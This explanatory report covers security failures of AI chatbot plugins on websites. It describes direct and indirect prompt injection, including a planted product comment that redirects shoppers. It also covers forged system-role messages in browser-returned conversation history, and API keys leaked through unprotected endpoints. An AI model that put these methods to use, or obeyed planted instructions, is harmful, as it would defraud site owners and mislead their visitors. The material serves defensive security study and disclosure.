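# Security failures of chatbots embedded in website plugins and content management systems

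## What is a website chatbot plugin, and whom does its security depend on?

A website chatbot plugin is an add-on that puts a chat window on a website and sends what visitors type to a commercial language model, which writes the replies. Online shops use these chatbots for customer service, and universities, charities and local governments have them too. Many of the people who run these sites do not program. They use a content management system (CMS), software such as WordPress for building and running a website without writing code, and add features by installing plugins, usually made by third parties. The language model runs on the computers of a model provider, a company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google that sells access to it.

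Each reply therefore depends on three or four parties, who may never have dealt with one another. The site owner picks the plugin and tells the chatbot how to behave. The plugin's author writes the code that assembles what the model reads, and the model provider trains the model to resist manipulation. Sometimes another company supplies the chatbot as a service and connects the website to the model provider. A mistake by any of them can undo the others' precautions, and the plugin's author can probably do this by accident most easily. Much of the public evidence comes from a group at the University of California, Santa Barbara. Their paper *When AI Meets the Web* (Kaya, Landerer and colleagues, 2025) examined 17 chatbot plugins and counted the websites that use them.

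### One question, two routes

Suppose a shopper on a site that sells water bottles opens the chat window and asks whether a certain bottle is dishwasher-safe.

On some sites the chatbot is a site-run plugin, which runs on the website's own server and calls the model with the site owner's API key. An API key is a secret string that identifies a paying customer to a model provider and lets anyone who holds it use that customer's account. On a shop's website, for example, the shopper's browser sends a question to an endpoint, an address on the shop's server that accepts requests from other software. The plugin combines the question with the system prompt and sends both to the model provider with the key. The system prompt is a set of standing instructions, entered by the owner on a settings page, that tell the model how to behave on the site. The model writes an answer, the provider charges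 the owner's account, and the plugin returns the answer to the browser. The key and the system prompt are both stored on the shop's server. The traffic doesn't pass through any machine belonging to the plugin's author, who normally sees none of it.

The other design is a hosted chat service. The owner pastes a vendor's script into the site, and the shopper's browser then sends questions to the vendor instead of the shop. The shop's server only delivers the page containing the chat window. The vendor's servers hold the system prompt, which the owner edits on a dashboard. Usually the vendor also holds the API key and charges the shop a periodic fee. The owner doesn't have to manage keys, but can't see what the vendor sends to the model. Kaya and colleagues had the same problem with all but one of the hosted services. Without access to the model provider's logs, they had to infer from the chatbots'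 answers how each service had labelled its messages.

Now the shopper asks, "And the lid?" The model needs the first question to make sense of this one, but it does not retain earlier messages. Someone has to keep this conversation history and send it to the model with each new message. The design does not determine who keeps it. Three of the 17 plugins hold a connection open for the length of the chat and keep the history in that connection. The other 14 treat each message as a separate request and store the history in one of three places: a server belonging to the site or the vendor, a storage feature at the model provider, or the shopper's own browser, which sends some or all of it back every time. Eight plugins, including both site-run plugins and hosted chat services, use the browser. Kaya and colleagues found that none of these eight checked whether the returned history matched what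 had been sent, so a visitor could falsify it.

A plugin can also expose the owner's API key. One plugin contacted the model provider directly from the visitor's browser, where anyone could find the key.

### What the model reads

The model receives a list of messages. Each has a message role, a label that shows where the message comes from and how much authority it has. There are usually four roles: system for the standing instructions, user for what the visitor types, assistant for the model's earlier replies, and tool for the output of other software. For the dishwasher question, the list might hold a system message with the shop's rules, an assistant message with the greeting that opens every chat, and a user message with the question.

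OpenAI uses slightly different names. Its *Model Spec* (2025), a published description of how its models should behave, reserves the system role for OpenAI and places customers' "developer" messages one step below. OpenAI's current programmers' guide also ranks developer messages above user messages. For a shop, the difference is mostly in name, since the developer message does the job that a system message does elsewhere.

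A general-purpose model has no information about this shop's bottles, so most plugins use retrieval. When the shopper asks about the dishwasher, the plugin searches stored text for relevant passages and adds them to the model's input along with the question. Fifteen of the 17 plugins include a crawler that extracts the website's visible text. Software then splits the text into passages and stores them in a searchable index, often at yet another company. Some plugins skip the search and add a whole document or the page the visitor has open. The crawlers mostly discard the page's structure and keep the words, so the shop's own product description and a stranger's review of the same bottle reach the model as the same kind of text.

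Many plugins now also give the model tools, which are functions it can call, such as a web search, an order lookup or an edit to the site. The plugin lists the available tools in its instructions to the model. If a question seems to need one, the model writes a request that names the tool and includes details such as an order number. Ordinary software, not the model, carries out the request and adds the result to the conversation as a tool message. The model then uses the result to continue. Without tools, a chatbot can only produce text, which limits what anyone gains by manipulating it, but with them the damage depends on what the tools can do.

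### Two kinds of prompt injection

All of this material, whatever its label, reaches the model as text, and the model cannot reliably distinguish instructions it should follow from text it should treat only as information. Attacks that exploit this are called prompt injection. The two kinds differ in who plants the instruction and who is harmed.

In direct prompt injection, a chatbot's user gives it instructions that override those of the site owner. For example, a visitor might get the bottle shop's chatbot to write computer programs. The shop pays for the generated text, either directly or through a vendor. In indirect prompt injection, instructions hidden in content the chatbot reads change its behaviour towards an innocent user. Kaya and colleagues based their test of this on a plausible scenario in which a competitor posts a comment on a product page, the crawler collects it, and a shopper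 who asks about that product gets search results for the competitor's bottles. The shopper has no reason to suspect anything, and the comment stays in the index, where it can affect later shoppers.

Sources define prompt injection differently. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) uses the term only when a third party misleads the model, for example through a comment on a listing or a review. OpenAI described defence against such attacks as a hard, open problem. Kaya and colleagues also distinguish prompt injection from jailbreaking, in which a user tries to get around the model provider's safety rules. When the shop's chatbot writes a sorting program, it breaks the shop's rule but possibly none of OpenAI's, and only the shop's instructions are there to prevent it.

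### The instruction hierarchy, and why labels matter

To protect the model itself against both kinds of injection, model providers rely mainly on a form of training. In the OpenAI paper *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) argued that models were vulnerable because they gave a developer's instructions much the same priority as text from strangers. They compared this to a computer on which every program runs with full control of the machine. They proposed ranking the sources, with system messages above user messages and tool output at the bottom, and training the model to respect that ranking.

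The model should still follow lower-ranked instructions when they are compatible with higher-ranked ones. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026), a later OpenAI paper, defines the rule exactly. The rule starts with the set of all possible replies and takes the roles in order of rank. For each role, it keeps only the remaining replies that satisfy that role's instructions. If there are none, it disregards those instructions and leaves the set unchanged. For example, if the shop's system message restricts the chatbot to questions about bottles, a shopper can still get an answer in Spanish, because many replies are both about bottles and in Spanish. But the chatbot disregards a request for a computer program, because no reply satisfies both the shop and the shopper.

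Wallace and colleagues taught this with two kinds of examples. For compatible instructions, they split a compound request into parts, placed the parts at different ranks and trained the model to answer as it would have answered the whole request. For conflicting instructions, they trained the model to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranking one. For indirect injection, they trained it to ignore any instruction found in web results. The method made GPT-3.5 Turbo 63% better at resisting attempts to extract its system prompt, but it also led the model to refuse some harmless requests.

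The training has improved since. Guo and colleagues used a second model to generate conflicting messages during training and adjust them to target the first model's remaining failures, while a simple program checked each reply. On 16 tests, the share of cases in which GPT-5-Mini followed the higher-ranking instruction rose from 84.1% to 94.1% on average. Against human attackers who could adapt their attacks, it rose from 63.8% to 88.2%, which still leaves a failure rate of about one in eight. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) also describes models that give a lower-ranking request too much weight even when every label is right. OpenAI wrote in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that its production models did not yet fully match the specification, and that the specification covers the model but not the whole product around it.

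For website chatbots, the more serious weakness is that the instruction hierarchy depends entirely on labels that someone else applies. The application sets each message's role, as OpenAI explains in the *Model Spec*, and customers may send any sequence of messages, including assistant messages the model never wrote. The model cannot detect whether there is a separate visitor, let alone identify which sentences came from that visitor. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) makes the same point about existing research methods, which assign authority by role labels that training fixes in advance.

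The rankings are sensible, but they depend on the plugin labelling each message correctly. OpenAI gives tool output and assistant messages no authority by default, and *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) ranks the user's current message above conversation history, and conversation history above tool output. If a plugin puts a stranger's product review in a system message, the model receives the review with the shop's authority. A plugin that accepts messages already labelled as system messages from a visitor's browser gives the visitor that same authority.

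Kaya and colleagues explain that training does not protect the model here because it covers attacks that arrive under low-ranking labels. Changing the label from user to system takes a single token and creates a situation the training did not cover. The newer work by Guo and colleagues does not seem to fix this, because it also puts hostile messages only in the lower-ranking roles. One of their tests did involve a fake system message, which the model resisted better after training, but that message still had a genuine low-ranking label that showed it was fake. A message that the plugin itself has labelled "system" has no such sign. In the experiments of Kaya and colleagues, direct injections worked far more often under the system and assistant roles than under the user role.

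Correct labelling is therefore up to whoever writes the plugin or runs the hosted service. The model provider cannot do it from outside, and the site owner usually has no setting for it.

### How many websites have one

Kaya and colleagues searched the WordPress plugin directory and got 116 results. They dropped those with fewer than 50 installations, those that used no language model or used one only to write content, those they could not get to run reliably, and those that an owner could not adapt with the site's own data. The remaining seven were all site-run. They also used search engines and comparison articles to pick ten "generic" plugins that work on any website, all hosted chat services.

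The researchers looked for the sites in Common Crawl, a public archive that periodically saves the code of billions of web pages. They searched it for the distinctive marker that each plugin leaves in the pages that carry it, and counted each domain once.

| | August 2024 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 WordPress plugins | 3,534 sites | 5,266 sites |
| 10 generic plugins | 6,883 sites | 12,208 sites |
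| Total | 10,417 sites | 17,474 sites |

The total grew by 68% in eight months. Part of that growth is probably due to missing data, because the researchers give no August 2024 figure for two plugins that accounted for 1,182 sites by April 2025. Without those two plugins, the growth is about 56%. The number of sites had risen almost linearly since January 2023, so the total is likely to be well above 17,474 by late 2026.

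Only about 0.027% of the 38.3 million domains in the August archive had one of the 17 plugins. Of these sites, 783 ranked among the million most popular domains, including 171 in the top 100,000. They included local governments, universities, manufacturers and international airports. The sites spanned 93 languages, and their most common subjects included health, finance, business and online shopping.

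The count depends heavily on which domains are searched. *Wild Chatbots*, an earlier poster from the same project by Landerer, Martinez and colleagues, reported 3,094 sites for 20 plugins in the July 2024 archive, a month before the count of 10,417. The search covered about four million domains drawn from the ten million most popular. It found far fewer sites, but they made up a larger share of the domains searched, roughly 0.08%, although the two lists of plugins differ and the comparison is only rough.

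Even the larger number is probably too low for website chatbots in general, because it covers only 17 products. WordPress is the only CMS whose own plugins the researchers searched for, partly because chatbots on some other systems, such as Wix, leave no clear marker in the page. Other systems do have chatbots. For example, Drupal's security advisory *AI (Artificial Intelligence)* (2026) concerns a chatbot module for the Drupal CMS.

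Kaya and colleagues also excluded enterprise services such as Zendesk, Intercom and Tidio because they considered them more expensive, more complex and "generally less prone" to the risks under study. That may be right, but they did not test it, so their findings are not evidence that those services are secure or insecure.

In another respect the number is too high, because a page can contain the marker without having a working chatbot. In September 2024 the researchers visited 200 random sites from their list. Of these, 195 were online, 180 still had the marker, 162 showed a chat window, and 125 had a chatbot that answered. If the same share held for the whole August list, about 6,500 of the 10,417 sites had a working chatbot.

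Site-run plugins failed more often than hosted chat services. Among chatbots whose windows appeared, 30 of the 69 site-run ones did not work, compared with seven of the 93 hosted ones. Thirteen of the site-run failures came from an exhausted OpenAI quota. Two more sites requested a model that the provider had retired, and another two had never selected a model. An automated check of three popular plugins found a similar pattern, with success rates of 76% and 96% for two hosted services and 53% for a site-run plugin. The site-run plugin's rate rose to 74% among the 100,000 most popular domains, which are more likely to have someone responsible for noticing failures.

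Kaya and colleagues take this as a sign that many owners lack the skill or money to keep a chatbot running. A quota can also run out for other reasons, such as outsiders using it up, and researchers cannot determine the cause by visiting the site. Still, an owner who hasn't noticed that the chatbot stopped answering probably isn't following security notices about it, though this is an inference, because the researchers counted broken chatbots and not missing updates. If it holds, it matters most for site-run plugins, whose developers can publish a fix but cannot make every owner install it. A vendor that fixes its own servers protects all its customers at once, but its mistakes can also affect all of them. By April 2025, the most popular hosted service in the study was on about 7,600 sites, more than all seven WordPress plugins combined.

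## What do vulnerability databases record about chatbot plugins, and what do they miss?

The security notices that a site owner might overlook come mainly from a few companies that keep public databases of WordPress flaws. These databases are the fullest record of how chatbot plugins have failed as ordinary web software. They contain very little about what happens between a visitor's message and the model, probably because few researchers have looked for flaws there.

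### How a flaw becomes a public record

Usually an outsider finds the flaw, often by reading the plugin's code, and reports it to the plugin's author or to a security company. The company checks the report, contacts the author and may pay the finder a bounty. It also reserves a CVE number, a public identifier for one vulnerability, and calculates a CVSS score, which rates technical severity from 0 to 10. The author releases a corrected version, or patch, and the company publishes the flaw. If the author never releases a patch, the company may publish the flaw anyway.

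Three companies do much of this work for WordPress. Wordfence makes a security plugin with a firewall and a malware scanner. It gives away its database and a basic version of the plugin, and charges for faster updates, monitoring and repairs, according to its *Quarterly WordPress Threat Intelligence Report* (2026). Patchstack sells access to its data, as well as rules that block attacks on known flaws. It also handles vulnerability reports for more than 1,000 plugin vendors, according to its *State of WordPress Security In 2026* (2026). WPScan, owned by Automattic, the company behind WordPress.com, sells businesses access to its data. All three gain if WordPress looks dangerous, so there is reason to be careful with their summary statistics. Single entries call for much less caution because other people can check them against the code.

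A flaw in MxChat, a small chatbot plugin, was recorded in the usual way. Wordfence reserved the CVE number on 18 September 2025, according to the copy of the official record in OffSeq's *CVE-2025-10705* (2025). The record was published about five weeks later, and WPScan's *MxChat* (2025) gives the version with the fix. The US, European and Chinese national databases all listed the flaw by the end of 23 October, as did Patchstack, according to the list of copies in Vulners' *CVE-2025-10705*. The one finding led to half a dozen entries, and the copies are not always kept up to date. When OffSeq last updated its page, in May 2026, it still described the patch as unconfirmed.

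A security company's customers can get protection before the public hears of a flaw. *100,000 WordPress Sites Affected by Privilege Escalation via MCP in AI Engine* (Wordfence, 2025) describes a flaw in AI Engine, a popular AI plugin, that let ordinary users gain administrator powers. Wordfence contacted the developer on 21 May 2025 and sent its paying customers a firewall rule the next day. The developer released a patch on 18 June, and users of Wordfence's free version got the rule on 21 June. Once a patch is out, anyone can compare the old and new code to see what changed, so site owners who rely on updates have to install them quickly.

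### How many flaws there are, and how fast attackers use them

Patchstack counted 11,334 new vulnerabilities in WordPress and its add-ons in 2025, 42% more than in 2024. Of these, 91% were in plugins and 9% were in themes, which control a site's appearance. Six were in WordPress itself. Patchstack judged 36% serious enough to need a blocking rule and 17% likely to be targeted in automated mass attacks. Developers had no fix ready for 46% of the flaws when the details became public.

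Patchstack also reported a median of five hours to mass exploitation for the most heavily attacked flaws. It measured from the release of its own blocking rule to the first attack it saw, and gave more weight to the flaws that attackers used most, so the figure describes the worst cases, not the typical plugin flaw. Such cases keep occurring. Arghire (2026), in *Critical WordPress Vulnerability Exploited Immediately After Disclosure*, reported that in September 2026 attackers were using a flaw in WordPress itself within hours of its disclosure.

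Hosting companies' defences stopped 26% of the attacks in a test by Patchstack, although many site owners assume that their host will stop such attacks. In a narrower test, limited to flaws that attackers were known to use, the defences stopped 12%. Results varied a lot between hosts, and Patchstack had an interest in a low number because it sells an alternative to these defences and offers hosts a free version of the test. Its explanation is still plausible: many attacks on WordPress plugins look like normal requests from a normal user, so a general-purpose firewall cannot identify the ones that the plugin should have refused.

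Still, chatbots are not necessarily a favourite target. Patchstack's list of the ten flaws that attackers tried most in 2025 includes no chatbot plugin, and neither does Wordfence's list for the first quarter of 2026.

The number of recorded vulnerabilities has risen sharply since. Wordfence added 2,738 in the first quarter of 2026, about 211 a week and 23.7% more than in the previous quarter, and 747 remained unpatched when the quarter ended. In one week of July, it added 311 (Wordfence, 2026). A third-party database that combines several sources had 12,986 entries for 2026 by the end of November, compared with 11,330 for all of 2025, according to WPVulnerability's *How dangerous are WordPress vulnerabilities?* (2026). October had the most entries of any month on record, with 2,193. The share rated high or critical was 44.3%, up from 29.4% in 2024.

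AI is clearly part of the reason. Introducing the podcast *Rudy Faile on How WordPress Is Fighting Exploding AI-Driven Vulnerabilities*, Wrigley (2026) said that AI had pushed security reports from a few dozen a month to several hundred, and that the total for 2026 already exceeded that of the previous 12 years combined. His guest runs security operations at Automattic. AI has also reduced the skill needed to find flaws. In *I’ve never hunted for a software vulnerability before*, Otto (2026), a journalist with no coding experience, described spending six hours with two free AI models to find a flaw in a plugin with more than 40,000 installations. The report passed validation within a day and received a CVE number.

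AI also produces bad reports. Patchstack complained of a significant increase in "slop", meaning incomplete or invalid reports from people hoping for an easy reward. These should not reach the databases if the checking works, but they take up reviewers' time. It is unknown how many of the published flaws AI found, because an entry normally credits a person and not the tools that person used. In *WordPress vulnerabilities in 2026*, Casares (2026) warned against concluding that plugin code had got worse. He attributed much of the longer-term growth in published flaws to more people looking for them and more organisations issuing CVE numbers.

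### What the entries for five chatbot plugins contain

The table below covers five WordPress plugins that can show visitors an AI chatbot and for which Patchstack or Wordfence showed a complete list of entries in 2026. The plugins are a convenience sample, but they range from about 300 installations to 100,000. The lists from Patchstack are *AI Engine*, *ChatBot* (a plugin now called WPBot), *AI ChatBot with ChatGPT and Content Generator by AYS* and *MxChat*, and the list from Wordfence is *Kognetiks Chatbot for WordPress*.

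Missing authorization means that the server carries out a request without checking whether the sender has the right to make it. Cross-site scripting (XSS) lets an attacker's code run in another person's browser as if it came from the website. SQL injection lets an attacker's input change the commands that a plugin sends to the site's database. File upload flaws let people store files that the server should refuse, including, in the worst case, programs. Server-side request forgery (SSRF) lets an outsider make the website's server contact an address the outsider chooses.

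Each entry counts once, in a category based on its title. If the title mentions both a missing check and its consequence, the entry counts as missing authorization. Two entries for actions that anyone could perform without logging in also count as missing authorization. Data exposure includes flaws that let someone read files on the server.

| | AI Engine | WPBot | Kognetiks | AYS | MxChat | All five |
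|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source, date in 2026 | Patchstack, 1 September | Patchstack, 4 July | Wordfence, 26 July | Patchstack, 3 August | Patchstack, March | |
| Installations | 100,000 | 5,000 | 600 | 300 | 1,000 | |
| Missing authorization | 3 | 9 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 20 |
| Data exposure | 5 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 9 |
| XSS | 4 | 14 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| SQL injection | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| File upload | 6 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
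| SSRF | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Other | 8 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 17 |
| Total | 32 | 35 | 9 | 7 | 2 | 85 |

The recorded flaws are mostly the same kinds found in other WordPress plugins. Missing authorization and XSS each make up just under a quarter of the entries. They were also the two most common types in Wordfence's figures for early 2026, at about 27% each.

Two types of vulnerability do seem more common in chatbot plugins. SSRF accounts for 7% of the entries here but less than 2% of Wordfence's. File upload accounts for 9% here and was not among the ten most common types in Wordfence's figures. Most of these entries belong to AI Engine, so the difference may reflect that plugin more than chatbot plugins in general. Still, a difference is to be expected, because chatbot plugins often fetch web pages and documents for the model to read and accept files from visitors, and both functions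 need checks that simpler plugins don't. The SSRF flaw in MxChat, for instance, was in the part that processes PDF files.

All 85 entries have a patch, but this overstates how well chatbot plugins are patched, because these five still have active developers. Wordfence's *AI Copilot*, which covers another AI chatbot plugin, lists an SQL injection flaw from May 2026 as unpatched. Wordfence's *WP-Chatbot for Messenger*, which covers an older plugin with about 3,000 installations, lists an unpatched flaw that lets anyone take over the chatbot's configuration. The counts also go out of date quickly. By July, MxChat had a third flaw, an XSS problem scored at 4.4 in *CVE-2026-13005* from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute.

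### One plugin's record

The chatbot plugin by AYS has few recorded vulnerabilities. The first two entries date from 27 September 2024 and affect versions up to 2.0.9. One is for a flaw that disclosed the site owner's OpenAI key, and the other is for functions that anyone could call without logging in. An entry for a data exposure flaw followed in October 2025.

In late November 2025 Patchstack listed two more flaws. One let outsiders upload media files, and the other let them make the server contact an address of their choice through a setting meant for Pinecone, a company that stores searchable indexes for chatbots. Patchstack added an access control flaw in February 2026. The last entry, from March, is a flaw that let outsiders change the API key in versions up to 2.7.5. By August the plugin had reached version 2.8.3, with seven patched flaws and none open.

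At least five of the seven flaws could be exploited without a login. Most let a stranger make the server do something that only the owner should be able to make it do, and mistakes of this kind were still turning up 17 months after the first report. A developer who learns that one function lacks a check can look for the same omission in all the others. The later entries suggest that nobody had done this thoroughly, though some of the functions may have been new.

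"Patched" means only that a fixed version exists. Patchstack does not show how many of the roughly 300 sites installed it, and the broken chatbots described earlier are a reason to doubt that all of them did. The ratio of flaws to installations (seven on 300 sites, compared with AI Engine's 32 on 100,000) means little, because the number of installations affects how much harm a flaw can do but not how many flaws a program contains.

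### The flaw that nobody reported

None of the 85 titles mentions prompt injection or a falsified conversation. The closest is an AI Engine entry from late August 2026, which concerns a missing access check that let people run AI queries without logging in, rather than a problem with what the model reads.

Chatbot plugins may still have such flaws even when the databases list none. The two most popular WordPress plugins that Kaya and colleagues examined each had more than ten CVEs, for common web flaws such as SQL injection. Yet both were among the eight plugins that did not check the conversation history, a flaw that went unnoticed for nearly two years.

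The researchers call this a blind spot in the security community. It probably results from how people test plugins. Testers looking for SQL injection or XSS send input that would disturb a database or run in a browser, then watch for that effect. A falsified message is ordinary text in the expected form, so the server handles it as usual, and the only visible result is a different answer from the model. A tester who doesn't know how models treat message roles has no reason to think anything went wrong.

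WPBot's record suggests that the habit persists. In June 2026 PRISM, Wordfence's AI system for finding flaws, received credit for an XSS flaw that outsiders could exploit through the conversation text they submitted, according to Wordfence's *WPBot*. In September another finder reported a flaw of the same description in a later version. At least two finders had therefore looked closely at how WPBot handles submitted conversations, but both reports deal with what the text could do in a browser. The listed entries don't show whether it could also mislead the model.

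Developers may not accept that there is a flaw. Kaya and colleagues told the developers of all eight affected plugins about the problem in October 2024, and four replied within three days. One objected that "some plugin workflows rely on the ability to modify messages". That plugin now logs a warning when it detects a falsified message, but it remains vulnerable.

### Does prompt injection count as a vulnerability?

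A prompt injection flaw can formally receive a CVE identifier when it affects a particular product and does recognisable damage. The standard catalogue of software weaknesses, from which Wordfence takes its categories, has had an entry for prompt injection since 2024. In 2025 Microsoft issued a CVE for its Copilot assistant because hidden instructions in an email could make it leak a user's data.

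Many attacks on website chatbots fit the CVE system badly. A CVE normally names a product and the affected versions, and a patch then fixes the flaw. But the tendency to follow planted text comes from the model, which the site owner may switch without changing the plugin, and no version of the plugin can remove the weakness completely. Severity is also hard to score, because CVSS rates harm to confidentiality, integrity and availability. If a visitor persuades a shop's chatbot to write a computer program, the chatbot leaks and alters nothing, but it costs the owner money, and CVSS has no category for financial loss.

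It is reasonable to give a plugin a CVE when the mistake is in its own code, as when it accepts a system message from a visitor's browser. That mistake is in particular lines of code, affects particular versions, and can be patched. It closely resembles the missing authorization flaws that the databases already list by the hundred. If the plugin labels messages correctly and the model still follows a visitor's malicious instructions, the weakness is mainly the model provider's, and a CVE for the plugin would give its author nothing definite to fix. By this standard, the unchecked conversation history qualified for an entry from the start, whatever the model did with it. The objection about workflows does not change this, since a plugin can let its own code modify messages without letting every visitor do so.

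### Why more CVEs need not mean a worse plugin

A plugin gains database entries when somebody examines it. Six of WPBot's 35 entries on Patchstack, with scores from 4.3 to 9.8, come from one review in October 2023, which Wordfence's *Several Critical Vulnerabilities Patched in AI ChatBot Plugin for WordPress* describes. Their publication raised the count without making WPBot any less secure. PRISM accounts for five of the 15 entries that Wordfence added for WPBot in 2026, up to October. AI Engine went from 20 entries at the end of 2025 to 32 by September 2026. Its developer runs a programme for receiving vulnerability reports, and Patchstack lists no such programme for the other three plugins discussed here that it covers.

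Totals also depend on how each database divides flaws into entries. One researcher is credited with four of the nine Kognetiks entries, all published on the same day. Three of the four describe the same missing check, on adding, updating and deleting an assistant, and another database might have listed them as one. Patchstack may have counted some WPBot flaws twice. It has an entry from 2024 for missing authorization in "multiple functions", and two more from 2026 for single functions in the same range of versions. Wordfence had 48 entries for WPBot in October, against Patchstack's 35 in July, but ten of the extra 13 are newer than the July count.

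A high CVSS score doesn't establish how much a flaw matters because, as WPVulnerability points out, CVSS rates the flaw in the abstract and not the risk to a particular site. A file upload flaw in Kognetiks has the maximum score of 10.0, but the plugin has 600 installations. The 2025 flaw in AI Engine scored 8.8, and that plugin has 100,000 installations, though not all of those sites would have had the affected feature switched on.

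MxChat may have only two entries because fewer people have read its code, so the count does not show that it is safer than AI Engine. Patchstack found that paid plugins also get less scrutiny, because researchers cannot easily obtain their code. When it looked for flaws in paid plugins in 2025, it judged 76% of those it received to be exploitable in real attacks.

The problem is worse for hosted chat services, because outsiders cannot read their code and a database of WordPress plugins does not cover flaws that only the vendor can fix. The most popular service that Kaya and colleagues studied also left the conversation history unchecked, on thousands of sites. A site owner who searched the plugin databases before choosing that service would have had little chance of learning about the flaw.

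## How do API keys leak from chatbot plugins, and what does a leak cost?

Leaked API keys, unlike falsified conversations, appear in the vulnerability databases. Testers probably notice them because they look like any other leaked secret, with the server sending private data to someone who shouldn't have it. Most of the public cases involve site-run plugins, where the exposed key belongs to the site owner. If a hosted chat service leaked a key, the vendor would usually bear the cost first.

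### What a thief can do with a key

A standard API key for Gemini, Google's family of language models, ties each request to a customer's project for billing and quota but doesn't identify the caller, according to Google's documentation. The provider may therefore have trouble telling a thief's requests from the owner's.

The obvious use of a leaked key is to run models at the owner's expense. A visitor who misuses the bottle shop's chat window is still constrained by the shop's system prompt and any message limits the plugin sets. Someone with the key can bypass both by sending requests straight to the provider, possibly to models far more expensive than the one the shop chose. Heavy use can also exhaust the account's quota, which stops the chatbot from answering customers.

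Some keys also give access to stored material. Leon's *Google API Keys Weren't Secrets. But then Gemini Changed the Rules* lists uploaded documents, datasets and cached text among the material a Gemini key can expose. Some chatbot plugins keep their retrieval documents or conversation histories with the model provider, and how much of this a thief can read depends on the provider and the key's permissions. A leak could do much more harm to a clinic that stores conversations with patients than to a shop that has uploaded only its public catalogue.

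### Keys in the visitor's browser

Kaya and colleagues found the most direct kind of leak in a plugin that calls OpenAI from the visitor's browser. The plugin gave every visitor the site owner's API key in plain text, and 133 websites used it in August 2024. The developer fixed part of the problem, but the rest remained even after the researchers sent a second notice. By April 2025, the plugin was on 203 sites.

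Disguising the key doesn't protect it if the plugin calls the API from the visitor's browser, because the browser must receive the key to use it, and visitors can inspect whatever their browsers receive. Google tells developers never to put keys in the code of web or mobile apps, and to make the calls from their own server instead.

Google does support one way for an app on a visitor's device to call Gemini, through Firebase, its toolkit for app developers. This method relies on App Check, a service that tries to verify that requests come from the developer's genuine app. According to Firerun's *Firebase Blocks AI Logic Apps Without App Check on Nov. 2* (2026), Firebase was to begin blocking requests without this verification on 2 November 2026, though developers could postpone the change until 21 January 2027. A plugin that exposes its owner's OpenAI key to every visitor has no comparable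 protection.

Moving the API call to the server hides the key, but unauthorized users may still be able to run up charges on the owner's account. According to Rapid7's *CVE-2026-15610* (2026), a flaw in WPBot let any logged-in user, even a basic subscriber, make the plugin reprocess the documents it had stored for retrieval. This used up the owner's paid credits with OpenAI, Google or another provider without exposing the key. Version 8.5.7 fixed the flaw. Plugin developers therefore have to check who may trigger a paid request as well as who may see the key.

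### Endpoints that give the key away

An API key stored on the server can still leak if the plugin sends it to visitors. The chatbot plugin by AYS, which has seven recorded flaws, let anyone obtain the owner's OpenAI key from the website without logging in. WPScan's *AI Chatbot with ChatGPT by AYS <= 2.0.9* (2024) disclosed this flaw, CVE-2024-7713, on 5 September 2024. Wordfence's *AI ChatBot with ChatGPT and Content Generator by AYS <= 2.0.9* (2024) traces it to a function that, judging by its name, the developer wrote for administrators. Version 2.1.0 fixed the flaw.

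A plugin probably has a function for returning the key because of its settings page, where many programs show the stored key so that the owner can check or edit it. A safer page shows only the last few characters and lets the owner type a replacement, so the server never sends the full key back to any browser, including the owner's.

Another plugin, Chatbot with ChatGPT, had an endpoint that returned the API key in encoded form. The endpoint did not properly check permissions, so outsiders could retrieve the key and decode it, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2024-6845* (2024). Version 2.4.6 fixed the flaw.

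Encoding rewrites data in other characters according to a published rule, usually so that it can pass safely through systems that accept only certain characters. Anyone who knows the rule can reverse it, so an encoded API key is unprotected even if it looks scrambled. Reversing encryption also requires a secret.

Encrypting the API key would have solved only part of the problem in CVE-2024-6845, where the essential fix was the permission check. A website can store its users' passwords as irreversible hashes because it only needs to check whether a typed password matches. But a plugin must send the original API key to the model provider with each request, so the server needs a way to recover it. If an endpoint decrypts the key before answering an unauthenticated request, encryption doesn't protect it. Encryption helps mainly when someone steals a copy of the database, for instance through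 SQL injection, and the decryption key is stored elsewhere.

In March 2026, vulnerability databases listed another flaw involving the AYS plugin's API key. Two functions, one that fetched the key and one that stored data, did not check whether the caller had permission. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-1336* (2026), a copy of the official record, states that outsiders could "view, modify or delete" the key. Deleting the key switches the chatbot off. Replacing it is harder to notice, because the chatbot may keep working while its requests go through an account that the attacker controls. The attacker might then be able to read visitors' conversations in that account's logs.

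Version 2.7.5 fixed part of the flaw and version 2.7.6 fixed the rest, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-1336* (2026). Sites that had updated only to 2.7.5 were still exposed.

AIWU, a plugin that combines a chatbot with tools for writing posts, leaked copies of the site owner's OpenAI key. *CVE-2026-6639* (2026), the entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), confirms the details. When an owner used a feature such as the bulk post generator, the plugin saved the task's settings in the website's database, including the key in plain text. A function for checking on tasks then returned these settings to anyone who requested them, along with the owner's prompts and the model's configuration. The plugin made its functions available to visitors who had not logged in and relied on a separate list to mark the ones that needed protection, but the developer had left this function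 off the list.

AIWU's design left any function the developer forgot to list open to everyone. In a plugin that refuses strangers by default, the same omission breaks the feature, and somebody soon complains. The flaw affected versions up to 1.4.6. The plugin also saved the key with every task, which created many copies to protect, when each task needed only a reference to a key stored in one place.

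None of these patches disables a copied key, which keeps working until the owner or the provider revokes it. For CVE-2024-7713, Wordfence recommends updating the plugin, which closes the endpoint but leaves any stolen key valid. Google's checklist for leaks is more complete: create a new key, switch the application to it, disable the old one and check the billing records for unfamiliar use. The owner can't rule out theft from the website's own records, because the thief's requests go straight to the provider.

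### Is a stolen key a "medium" problem?

Three of these four flaws have a CVSS score of 5.3, which counts as medium severity.

| Flaw | Plugin | Affected versions | What an outsider could do | CVSS score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-7713 | AYS | up to 2.0.9 | read the key | 5.3 |
| CVE-2024-6845 | Chatbot with ChatGPT | before 2.4.6 | read and decode the key | 5.3 |
| CVE-2026-1336 | AYS | up to 2.7.5 | read, change or delete the key | 5.3 |
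| CVE-2026-6639 | AIWU | up to 1.4.6 | read the key, prompts and model settings | 7.5 |

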